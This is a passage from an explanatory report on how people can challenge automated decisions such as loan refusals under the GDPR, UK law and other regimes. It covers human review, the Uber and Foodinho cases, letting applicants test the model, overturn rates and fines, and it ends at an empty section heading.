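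The lender should therefore publish one contact but accept challenges through any channel. It can make one team responsible for every case and train all other staff to recognise a challenge and forward it the same day. This costs more than a mailbox, because the training has to include branch staff and whoever runs the lender's social media accounts. The letter can name the team, so that it stays correct when someone leaves. The team can then give each applicant the name of the person handling their case.

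### Whether people know and use these contacts

There is more evidence that people want to be able to challenge decisions than that they know whom to contact. Project ExplAIn, the research behind the ICO and Turing guidance, held citizens' juries in February and March 2019, where members of the public heard from expert witnesses about several uses of AI. The jurors then voted individually on how important an explanation was and how much its absence mattered to them, according to HeRC, a health data research centre in Manchester.

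Hubbard (2019) reported for the ICO, in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, that jurors considered explanations more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, where they preferred to know that a decision was accurate. They wanted explanations in the first two areas partly so that they could challenge decisions. But the jurors were discussing scenarios, and they voted on explanations, not designated contacts. Someone who values the chance to challenge a decision may still not know how to do so after a real refusal.

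The project also held industry roundtables, which identified the lack of a standard approach to internal accountability as a problem. *Project ExplAIn* (2019), the ICO's interim report, describes such an approach as useful for assigning responsibility. An organisation that has not decided who is responsible for its AI system will struggle to tell customers whom to contact.

More recent figures suggest that many UK businesses are unprepared for the new complaints duty, which applies to all organisations that handle personal data. The ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) reports that more than two in three of the businesses aware of the Data (Use and Access) Act either did not know whether the duty applied to them or wrongly thought that it did not. The figure leaves out businesses that had never heard of the Act, which are probably no better prepared.

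Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. If so many deactivations are mistaken, a contact who can get them reversed quickly matters a lot to workers. The figures do not cover whom the workers had to contact or how long they waited.

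The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, brought complaints from 171 French Uber drivers to the French data protection authority. The case concerned automated deactivations and other incidents between 2018 and 2022. It led the Dutch authority to fine Uber €824,990,000 in 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Such a complaint can change a company's practices, but it is far too slow for a driver who needs their account back within a week.

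Better figures may come from the UK, where ministers can make regulations requiring controllers to report how many complaints they receive. A low number would still be ambiguous. If the lender refuses 2,000 people and 20 of them contact it, the other 1,980 may have accepted the decision or may not have known they could question it. The lender could find out by calling 100 of them and asking whom they would contact about a mistake in their file.

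## Contesting a decision and having a person review it

When the applicant telephoned on 16 November to say they had repaid the car loan, they used three rights at once: to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A lender can honour one of these rights and still fail on another. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists all three, as does Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which calls the second making "representations".

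### Three rights in one telephone call

*Making representations* means giving the lender facts or arguments, such as proof of the repayment. *Human intervention* is a review by a person who can change the decision. *Contesting* means disputing the outcome.

If the lender's online form stores the applicant's proof but sends it to nobody, the applicant has made representations without any human intervening. If an employee does intervene, but sees the same outdated credit report in the file and confirms the refusal without reading the proof, the employee has ignored those representations.

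The right to contest is the vaguest of the three. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that legal scholars have called it "barely articulated" in the GDPR. The regulation does not state what standard a lender should apply when judging a challenge. A lender could therefore choose to reverse a refusal only when the data were wrong, or also when the reviewer thinks the model missed something.

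The EU list covers automated decisions that rely on a contract or on consent. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards. The UK list covers every solely automated decision with significant effects.

The ICO's draft guidance accepts that people may use all three rights whenever they challenge a decision, so a lender needs only one procedure. The draft applies the same one-month limit, with a possible extension, to all three.

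### What the reviewer needs

Under the draft, the review must allow for a different outcome. The ICO adds that reviewers should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, and the training to understand the system's outputs, limits and risks. They should see all the data and original facts that the system used, consider any new evidence from the person, and complete the review before the organisation applies a new decision.

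In the loan case, the reviewer opens the decision record, reads the proof of repayment and runs the archived scorecard without the car loan. The estimate falls to 24%, so the reviewer approves the loan. The draft also recommends keeping a record of the review, which would list the proof, the new estimate and the reviewer's reason.

This reviewer can correct data and weigh evidence that the scorecard has no field for, but cannot change the 25% cut-off. An applicant's argument that 25% is too strict for everyone has to go to the head of consumer lending.

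According to the ICO, the affected person must be able to start the review, so spot checks do not satisfy the safeguard. Re-examining one in fifty automatic refusals is useful quality control for a lender, but the lender must still review the case of anyone who asks.

### Brazil, South Korea and the new EU credit rules

Other laws divide these rights differently:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain | Must a human review the decision? |
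|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) and UK Article 22C | Solely automated, with significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing for their views, and a way to contest | Yes |
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated, affecting the person's interests | A review, and information about the criteria and procedures | No |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Fully automated | An explanation; also a right to refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties | A human may reprocess the case, but the organisation can also simply not apply the decision |
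| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a hearing for their views, and a review of the assessment and the credit decision | Yes |

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally required a natural person to conduct the review. The government removed that requirement before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A Brazilian lender may therefore have software review a refusal. Software could correct the mistake about the car loan by running the model again with the right data, but it could not weigh the applicant's nine years in the same trade if the model has no field for experience.

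South Korea's right to refuse a decision, which seems stronger than a right to a review, does not apply when the organisation relies on consent, a specific law or a contract. A lender can often rely on the contract the applicant is asking for, which would leave the applicant with only the right to an explanation.

The Consumer Credit Directive makes the largest difference to borrowers in the EU. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover any assessment that *involves* automated processing. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, they therefore let a borrower demand a review even if a loan officer took a meaningful part in the refusal. The applicant in the loan case was refused on 11 November, nine days too early. They could use the new right if they applied again and their country has written the directive into national law.

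Article 18(8) does not specify what training or authority the reviewer needs, and it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who refused the loan. The same officer could therefore review the borrower's case again, using the same file and score.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

The best-known judgments on token human review come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

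Uber argued that people had made those decisions. It said that software detected possible fraud, a specialised team investigated, and two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The lower court accepted this as proof of meaningful human intervention, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The appeal court overturned that finding and treated the decisions as solely automated, the barristers' chambers Fountain Court report.

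WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the court's reasons. Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

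These findings concern human involvement before a decision, but they also apply to a review afterwards. Approval by two employees adds little if both see only the same fraud signal. To prove that its reviews are real, a company needs cases in which the affected person supplied something new and the reviewer responded to it. Uber lost because it had no evidence of reviews that could have ended differently. The court did not hold that every review requires a conversation.

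One issue in the Ola case was a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three judgments, reports that the court wanted drivers to receive enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But the court gave drivers a right to this information only for solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision.

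### Why an explanation may not be enough

The drivers wanted information partly to check whether Uber's accusations were true. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that the debate about algorithms has confused explaining a decision with being able to challenge it. An explanation gives an organisation's reasons for a decision, but a challenger needs evidence to show that the decision was wrong.

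Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. Applied to the refused loan, they are:

| Point of failure | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The letter gives no reason for the refusal |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter blames "existing debts" but does not list them |
| Evidence without a forum | The applicant sees the repaid car loan on the list, but nobody accepts challenges |
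| A forum without standards | A reviewer accepts or rejects challenges as they please |
| Standards without remedies | The lender admits the mistake and leaves the refusal in place |

Rules on explanation mainly address the first point. Stewart tested how much the second matters using 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields from employment to criminal justice. Among the resolved cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had full or partial access to evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. The one win without access came in 2021, when public pressure led California to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

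The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access to evidence won 94% of cases whether they received a detailed explanation or none. Challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost all four of their cases.

As Stewart acknowledges, the contrast does not show that access causes success. Lawyers decline cases they cannot prove, judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies facing damaging documents tend to settle. These patterns would produce a gap even if the evidence had no effect. Most of the cases are also American, and US rules on evidence differ from those in the EU.

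A single researcher coded every case, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether there were 120 or 121 resolved cases. A bigger problem is the rule for borderline cases, which counted challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim and no access if they had only general claims. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of access, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

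Evidence also did not help challengers when the law gave them no claim. In six cases against online platforms, challengers had full access and still lost because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Similarly, an applicant who thinks a lender's 25% cut-off is too strict may know exactly how the lender chose it and still find no GDPR rule that it breaks.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

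Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by mathematical argument. They distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. Advice to wait until March, when the applicant will have been in the job for a year, is recourse and assumes that the refusal was correct. The proof that the applicant repaid the car loan is a ground for contesting the refusal.

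Common explanation methods rarely give people grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that someone with an almost identical file got a loan. This shows at most that the lender made an error somewhere among similar cases. The applicant may reasonably think that similar people deserve the same answer, but the error may have been approving the other person.

Three kinds of evidence can make a stronger challenge. The first is *incorrect data*, when the correct data would have led to a different result. The repaid car loan is an example, and a lender that trusts its own model has no good reason to resist such a challenge. The second is *overruling evidence*, relevant facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. This is harder to judge because no model calculates how much the contract should count, so the applicant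 and the reviewer have to argue about it.

The third is *predictive multiplicity*. Developers could usually have trained many models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the supplier trains 100 such models on the same data, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve. Whatever the right answer is at the lender's own cut-off, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. If approval is right, 60 are wrong, and if refusal is right, 40 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

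probability of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.40, 0.60) = 0.40.

This assumes that the data are accurate and that the lender has no reason to prefer one of the models. The formula alone is also a limited ground for reversal, because the smaller of two shares can never exceed 50% and so cannot show that a refusal was probably wrong. The split itself can be more persuasive. If 90 of the 100 models would approve and the lender happens to use one of the ten that refuse, the formula gives only 10%, but the applicant has a good argument for a careful review.

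### Letting people test the model

Both papers propose letting people who receive an unfavourable decision change the inputs themselves and see what the model returns. The applicant could remove the car loan and see the estimate fall from 31% to 24%. They could also test a change the lender would never have mentioned, such as having lived in the country for ten years instead of two.

The kind of explanation suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes how different data would have changed the result, but the controller chooses which data to change. Stewart's proposal would let the affected person choose. They would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If the organisation had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. If an apparently irrelevant edit changed the score by a large amount,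 the person could appeal on that ground, and the organisation would have to justify the change.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to submit additional evidence, as part of their right to express a point of view. They add that the right to an explanation might cover testing how changed inputs affect the decision. The ICO's reading of the right to express a point of view is close to theirs, and includes the chance to provide information that the organisation missed. Their reading of the right to an explanation goes well beyond anything the Court of Justice has required.

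One objection to letting applicants test the system is that they would learn how to cheat. Someone who discovers that a year in the job lowers the estimate might claim a year they have not worked. The lender can prevent this if it checks the answer against payslips, but not if it relies on the applicant's word. Stewart points out that American civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords without the gaming that critics might have predicted. In fraud detection, some of the people testing the system would be fraudsters, so Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to test it.

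Companies could also cheat. A lender might programme the test version to ignore the edits people try most often, much as carmakers programmed engines to pass emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for companies that treat test inputs differently.

The objection about trade secrets is stronger than Stewart allows. Stewart argues that 50 tests cannot reveal a complex model because they cover less than 1% of the possible combinations of inputs, but they can reveal a simple scorecard. Suppose the form has ten questions with five possible answers each. The applicant's own answers give the starting estimate, which leaves 40 other answers to try one at a time. Each result reveals the points for one answer. For example, a fall from 31% to 24% means a difference of 0.35 points. After 40 tests the applicant would know the whole scorecard and could publish it.

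The models that are easiest to explain are also the easiest to copy. A lender could reduce the risk of copying by showing only whether a result is above or below the cut-off, or by letting applicants test only the answers in dispute. But the second limit would stop applicants from looking for discrimination they merely suspect, which is one of the main reasons for letting them test the model.

Costs depend on how many people use the right. Stewart estimates that companies spend €15 to €50 answering a GDPR access request. If 300 refused applicants ran tests at that price, the lender would pay between €4,500 and €15,000, plus the cost of building the interface. Predictive multiplicity would cost more, because somebody has to train the additional models and check that they are fair. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation that cannot afford to support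 challenges should automate the decision at all. That is a reasonable standard for a bank, but a lender with three employees could meet it only by buying the service from its supplier.

### Whether human reviewers correct errors

All these rights depend on a person noticing when the model is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Requiring oversight can even do harm, Green argued, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems. Green therefore wanted agencies to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

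Later experiments support much of this criticism. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's advice as the fair one's.

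In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with recommendations from simulated AI models. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the model favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

Training does not reliably stop people from accepting an AI system's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group received correct suggestions from a language model for six diagnostic cases, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, but many evidently did not notice the errors.

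None of these participants was handling a complaint. They saw the AI's advice while making up their minds, and nobody told them where it might be wrong. The reviewer in the loan case has a bank letter confirming that the car loan no longer exists, and only has to compare it with the credit report. The experiments are a better guide to what would happen if the applicant wrote only that the refusal felt unfair. The reviewer would then have to look for an error without help, while seeing the 31% figure, and might well find the refusal reasonable.

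The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures do not measure how many errors the checks caught, so they cannot show how well reviewers perform.

A lender can measure this with test files, as it can for loan officers. It could give its reviewers 50 invented challenges, 25 of which rest on a real mistake. It should count both the mistakes they miss and the correct refusals they reverse, since a reviewer who reverses every refusal would catch all 25 mistakes.

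### What an overturn rate shows

Many organisations already have an *overturn rate* from real challenges, which is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers reverse. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applications in a year, 300 applicants challenge the refusal, and reviewers reverse 90. The overturn rate is 90 / 300, or 30%.

The lender cannot tell how many of its 10,000 refusals were mistakes, because nobody has looked at 9,700 of them again. Reviewers found mistakes in 90 of the other 300, or 30%, but the rate may be different among the rest. The lender therefore cannot conclude that its model was wrong about 3,000 people, or that it made only 90 mistakes (0.9%) and has corrected them all.

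The people who challenge a refusal are a self-selected group. Someone who spots a repaid loan in the letter is more likely to call than someone who finds nothing wrong, which would make errors rarer among unchallenged refusals. But people who read the language poorly or distrust banks are less likely to call, even when the lender has made a mistake. If the model also works worse for them, as the boosted trees did for newcomers, errors could be more common among unchallenged refusals.

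The overturn rate also depends on how hard it is to complain. If the lender moved its telephone number to the last page of its website, perhaps only the 100 applicants with the clearest proof would still complain. If reviewers reversed 60 of those refusals, the rate would double to 60%, although the lender would have corrected 30 fewer mistakes.

The ICO is right to treat frequent reversals as a warning sign, since they may indicate a fault in the system. But a low reversal rate is weak evidence that the system works, because reviewers who uphold every decision produce a rate of zero even if the system is faulty.

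A random re-review would provide the missing figure. Suppose the lender picks 400 of the 9,700 unchallenged refusals at random and has reviewers examine them as carefully as if the applicants had complained. They find that 20 were wrong:

| | Refusals | Reversed or found wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Random sample of the unchallenged | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Estimate for all the unchallenged | 9,700 | about 485 | 5% |

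A sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the true number is probably between 280 and 690. On the central estimate, the lender made about 575 mistakes in total, and challenges corrected 90 of them, or roughly one in six. At 15 minutes a file, the re-review takes 100 hours of work.

Even this estimate is probably too low if reviewers use only the lender's files. The file in the loan case still listed the car loan, so a reviewer who relied on it would have confirmed the refusal. To find such errors, the lender would have to order new credit reports for the sample, or call the applicants and ask whether the main facts are right.

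The lender should also reopen the 20 cases it found and look for what they have in common. If 14 of the 20 people had recently repaid a loan, the lender can search for other refused applicants in the same position and correct their cases without waiting for a complaint.

### Going to the regulator or to court

If the reviewer upholds the refusal, or nobody replies, the applicant can complain to the supervisory authority under Article 77 of the GDPR or go to court under Article 79. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people may use both routes at the same time. Complaining to the authority is free, but an applicant who goes to court may need a lawyer.

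Uber's drivers have used both routes, and both were slow. The collective complaint behind the Dutch fine dates from 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority fined Uber over other parts of that complaint in 2023 and 2024, but did not address the automated deactivations until August 2026. It found no human intervention in those decisions. Uber maintains that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

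According to the drivers' union ADCU, a court ruled six months after the Amsterdam judgments that Uber had still not complied with the order to explain its deactivations, and imposed penalties of €584,000.

In another case before the Dutch courts, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention, according to a document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. Few drivers would sue over the price of one ride, so a collective action may be the only practical way to contest decisions that are individually small but together determine a driver's income.

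## What follows when an organisation cannot account for a decision

An applicant whose challenge succeeds gets the loan, but that alone does not penalise the lender for keeping poor records or sending a letter that explained nothing. Other parts of the GDPR address those failures by allowing a supervisory authority to issue orders and fines, and a court to order the lender to comply or pay compensation.

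### Orders and fines

Suppose the lender has overwritten its scorecard and cannot show how it arrived at 31%. Article 58 allows the authority to demand documents, audit the lender and enter its premises. The authority can then reprimand the lender, order it to answer the applicant, order it to change its processing by a set date, or ban the processing, but it cannot use these powers to grant the loan. A ban on scoring might cost the lender more than a fine, because officers would have to assess all 10,000 applications themselves.

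In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21, 2024), the Court of Justice held that a supervisory authority does not have to take corrective action over every breach it finds, for instance when the controller has already put things right.

Article 83 divides fines into two tiers:

| Failure | Provision broken | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| The lender cannot demonstrate that it followed the data protection principles | Article 5(2) | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |
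| It does not explain an automated refusal on request, or offers no human review | Articles 15 and 22 | The same |
| It disobeys an order from the authority | Article 58(2) | The same |
| It has no processing register or DPIA, or its DPO has a conflict of interests | Articles 30, 35 and 38 | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover |

Article 24, which requires appropriate organisational measures, is not in either tier of fines. An authority can enforce it by order but has to rely on another article to impose a fine. The fixed maximum fines for the two tiers in the UK are £17.5 million and £8.7 million.

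The percentages matter only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, because 4% of that sum is €20 million and 2% is €10 million. A lender with a turnover of €40 million therefore faces a ceiling of €20 million rather than 4% of its turnover, €1.6 million. In 2022, a court in Milan treated the percentage as the ceiling when it annulled a €2.6 million fine on the delivery company Foodinho because the fine came to 7.29% of turnover. *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* (Resta, 2023) explains how Italy's Court of Cassation corrected this in September 2023. The case went back to Milan for a new decision on the amount, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*. Every fine must still be proportionate, so a small lender is unlikely to be fined anywhere near the ceiling.

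In C-60/22 (2023), the CJEU held that the lack of a complete processing register or an agreement between joint controllers does not by itself make processing unlawful, and so does not entitle a person to have their data erased or its processing restricted. An asylum seeker had sued Germany. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 May 2023, C-60/22, Bundesrepublik Deutschland (BAMF)* recounts that the migration office sent the court extracts from the asylum seeker's electronic file but could not produce either document.

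According to HÄRTING's *Good things come in threes*, the Court reasoned that such a gap does not in itself show a breach of the accountability principle. Otherwise, almost any missing form would move a controller from the lower tier of fines to the upper one. Grant Thornton's *Recent case law of the CJEU in the field of GDPR* notes that the Court thought a similar conclusion possible for controllers' other duties, which probably include the DPIA. An applicant could not have their data erased merely because the lender had skipped its DPIA, but the authority could still fine the lender and order it to carry one out.

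Fines also require intent or negligence, but no individual has to be identified as responsible. This fault requirement comes from the CJEU's judgment in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), which concerned a property company that had stored tenants' data for longer than necessary. Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) describes it as a low threshold, which the Court took from EU antitrust law. A controller is at fault if, in IEU Monitoring's words, it "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if its managers did not know about the conduct.

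In the loan case, the lender might escape a fine for using the outdated credit report if it had no reason to think the applicant had repaid the car loan. But if a reviewer then ignored the applicant's proof of repayment, the lender would struggle to deny negligence.

### Compensation and court orders

Under Article 82, the applicant can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. The damage does not have to be financial or reach a minimum level of seriousness, but it must be verifiable, according to a case summary by BayLfD (2023), a Bavarian data protection authority. If the lender wrongly refused the applicant the €8,000 loan at 7% interest and they therefore borrowed the money elsewhere at 12%, they would pay about €917 more over 48 months.

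The few known awards are of a similar size. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a regional court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score. A lawyer could easily cost more than that, although Article 80 lets people have a non-profit organisation act for them.

Missing records can hurt the applicant even though the lender bears the burden of proving that it complied. If the lender has lost the scorecard, it cannot prove that it used accurate data, so the court may well find a breach. But the applicant has to show that the breach caused the €917 loss. To do that, they need to know that the estimate would have fallen to 24% without the car loan, and nobody can recalculate it any more. National rules of evidence determine whether a judge may also count the missing records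 against the lender when deciding what caused the loss.

The applicant can also sue under Article 79 without claiming damage, either where the lender is established or where the applicant lives. A court can order the lender to explain the refusal or correct the data. Where national law allows, it can also add penalties for delay, as a Dutch court did when Uber failed to explain its deactivations.

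If the supplier shares responsibility for the damage, the applicant can claim the full amount from either company. Whichever pays can then recover the other's share.

### Fines over automated decisions and risk models

Authorities have published only a modest number of fines over decisions of this kind. The table lists the best-documented ones:

| Organisation | What the authority found | Fine | What happened next |
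|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Kreditbank, Berlin, May 2023 | No comprehensible reasons for an automated credit card refusal | €300,000 | The bank accepted the fine |
| A finance company, Hamburg, September 2025 | Inadequate answers to customers whom it had automatically refused credit cards | €492,000 | The company accepted the fine |
| Foodinho, Italy, June 2021 | No DPIA and no safeguards for automated decisions about riders, among other breaches | €2.6 million | Annulled in Milan, then sent back by the Court of Cassation |
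| Foodinho, Italy, November 2024 | Again no adequate safeguards, among other breaches | €5 million | The company said it would pay a reduced sum |
| Minister of Finance, Netherlands, November 2021 | Unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality in childcare benefits | €2.75 million | The government did not contest it |
| Minister of Finance, Netherlands, April 2022 | An unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters | €3.7 million | The government did not contest it |
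| Uber, Netherlands, August 2026 | Automated deactivation of drivers without human intervention | €824,990,000 | Uber appealed |

In both German cases, the customers had good reason to distrust the result. The Berlin customer had a high income and a good credit history, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of published fines. The Hamburg company had refused several customers with good credit and then failed to explain why. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the Hamburg authority's interim report, notes that the authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures.

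These fines were large by local standards. The Berlin fine was 55% of the €549,410 that the city's authority imposed in 2023, a total given in *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, a notice on the city's website. The Hamburg fine was 63% of the roughly €775,000 that Hamburg's authority imposed in the first nine months of 2025. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025) mentions a €2.7 million fine in a comparable case, apparently the Dutch authority's decision on the credit agency Experian.

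Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy, changed little after its first fine. In October 2022 one of its riders died in an accident during a delivery in Florence, and the system then sent a deactivation message to the rider's account. The company said that an employee had closed the account to prevent misuse and that the message was a mistake. Press reports about the message prompted the Italian authority, the Garante, to inspect the company.

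The inspectors had Foodinho employees log in to the platform and explain its "excellence score" for riders. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45% of the score, customer ratings for 33%, work at busy times for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and temporarily blocked accounts 53,861 times, for reasons such as an expired document.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) counted the 2021 decision against Foodinho because the company had made no significant change since. The Milan judgment may partly explain the lack of change, since its annulment of the first fine was in force for much of that time. Foodinho also said it had not known that its Spanish parent company's platform gave riders a fixed rating and sent their data to third parties. The Garante regarded this ignorance as gross negligence, because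 a company that uses such complex technology has to check it. A lender that knows nothing about its supplier's model could expect a similar finding.

Under the accompanying orders, Foodinho had 60 days to give riders a way to obtain human intervention, train the staff responsible and allow them to disregard the algorithm's output. It also had to start testing whether the results were accurate. JD Supra reports that the Garante had imposed a similar testing duty on the delivery company Deliveroo and fined it €2.5 million.

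Foodinho did not contest the 2024 orders and had the 60-day deadlines extended to 150 days, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Italian law halves a fine that a company settles instead of appealing, so the €5 million fine fell to €2.5 million, slightly less than the disputed 2021 fine.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

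The Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed childcare benefits from them, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. One of its tools was a self-learning model that selected applications for manual checks. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The Dutch data protection regulator's decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), found this discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, so the tax office could have used a less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with residence status. The regulator fined the Minister of Finance, as controller, €1 million for the indicator, €1 million for using nationality to search for organised fraud, and €750,000 for keeping records of dual nationality that the tax office did not need. The minister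 could not show that the fraud searches had required nationality, and admitted all the breaches. Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021) reported that the state secretary responsible for benefits found the fine "very painful".

The tax office had stopped all three practices by June 2020, more than a year before the fine, so the fine cannot have caused those changes. The investigation, which followed a tip in April 2017, may have contributed to them.

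The second Dutch fine concerned a blacklist where the tax office recorded signs of fraud. Many entries were wrong, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. The total was made up of six fines, which the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) listed in a letter to parliament. One was €450,000 for failing to ask the DPO's advice during the DPIA, almost as much as the Hamburg company paid for not giving its customers an explanation.

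Authorities rarely fine a breach of Article 5(2) on its own. One exception is the football club VfB Stuttgart, which ComplyCloud's *GDPR Casebook 2023* lists as having neglected the accountability principle. The German, Italian and Dutch tax decisions above rest on other provisions, such as fairness, accuracy and the right to an explanation. Accountability seems to matter more as a rule about who must produce the evidence than as a separate offence.

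### Whether having to answer improves decisions

Supporters of accountability hope it will prevent bad decisions as well as punish them. They reason that an organisation takes more care when it expects questions, that the questions can reveal faults, and that the organisation suffers when faults are revealed.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychology experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically only when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who learn afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to defend it. A lender would therefore gain more from telling officers in advance that a colleague may examine any file than from asking for reasons after a complaint.

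An organisation has less reason to expect questions from a regulator. The privacy campaign group noyb calculated from official statistics that only about 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This figure does not measure how many offenders go unpunished, because some cases involve no breach and authorities resolve others by other means.

Enforcement Tracker lists about 3,050 fines, 116 of them in Germany, but it clearly misses many. Hamburg alone closed 15 fine proceedings in the first nine months of 2025, and DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports 14 up to July 2024. Even if the real number of fines were several times higher, it would be small for a law that applies to millions of organisations.

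The economics of deterrence make this a problem. A fine *F* deters a company that considers nothing else only if the yearly probability of paying it, *p*, is high enough to outweigh the yearly saving *S* from breaking the rules:

*p* × *F* > *S*.

If proper explanations and reviews cost the lender €60,000 a year, they would save it money only if the chance of a fine as large as Hamburg's €492,000 were otherwise above 12% a year. That is far higher than most lenders can plausibly expect.

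One reply is that a lender wants to find its mistakes anyway, because it loses good customers by refusing them wrongly. But this interest is weakest for people near the cut-off. With a corrected risk of 24%, the lender's expected profit on the applicant's loan is

0.76 × €1,333 − 0.24 × €4,000 ≈ €53.

The same mistake costs the applicant about €917 in extra interest. The lender has little commercial reason to look for such errors, so the applicant needs a legal right to make it check.

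There is better evidence that questions can reveal faults. Investigators found the nationality indicator in the Dutch model and the fixed rating in Foodinho's platform, and challengers in Stewart's collection of cases mostly won once they had evidence about the system. However, somebody has to become suspicious first. The German customers had reason to be suspicious because they knew that their credit was good, but an applicant with two late payments would probably have assumed that the refusal was correct and never asked about it.

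Fines for discovered faults vary enormously. The Milan court that annulled Foodinho's first fine compared it with an average Italian fine of 0.0019% of turnover, or €1,900 for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Dutch benefits fine came to between €4 and €5 per household receiving the benefit in a single year, and the state in effect paid it to itself. Uber's fine, if it survives the appeal, is large enough for any board to take seriously. For most other companies, an order to rebuild their procedures is likely to be a stronger incentive than the accompanying fine.

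### Compliance on paper

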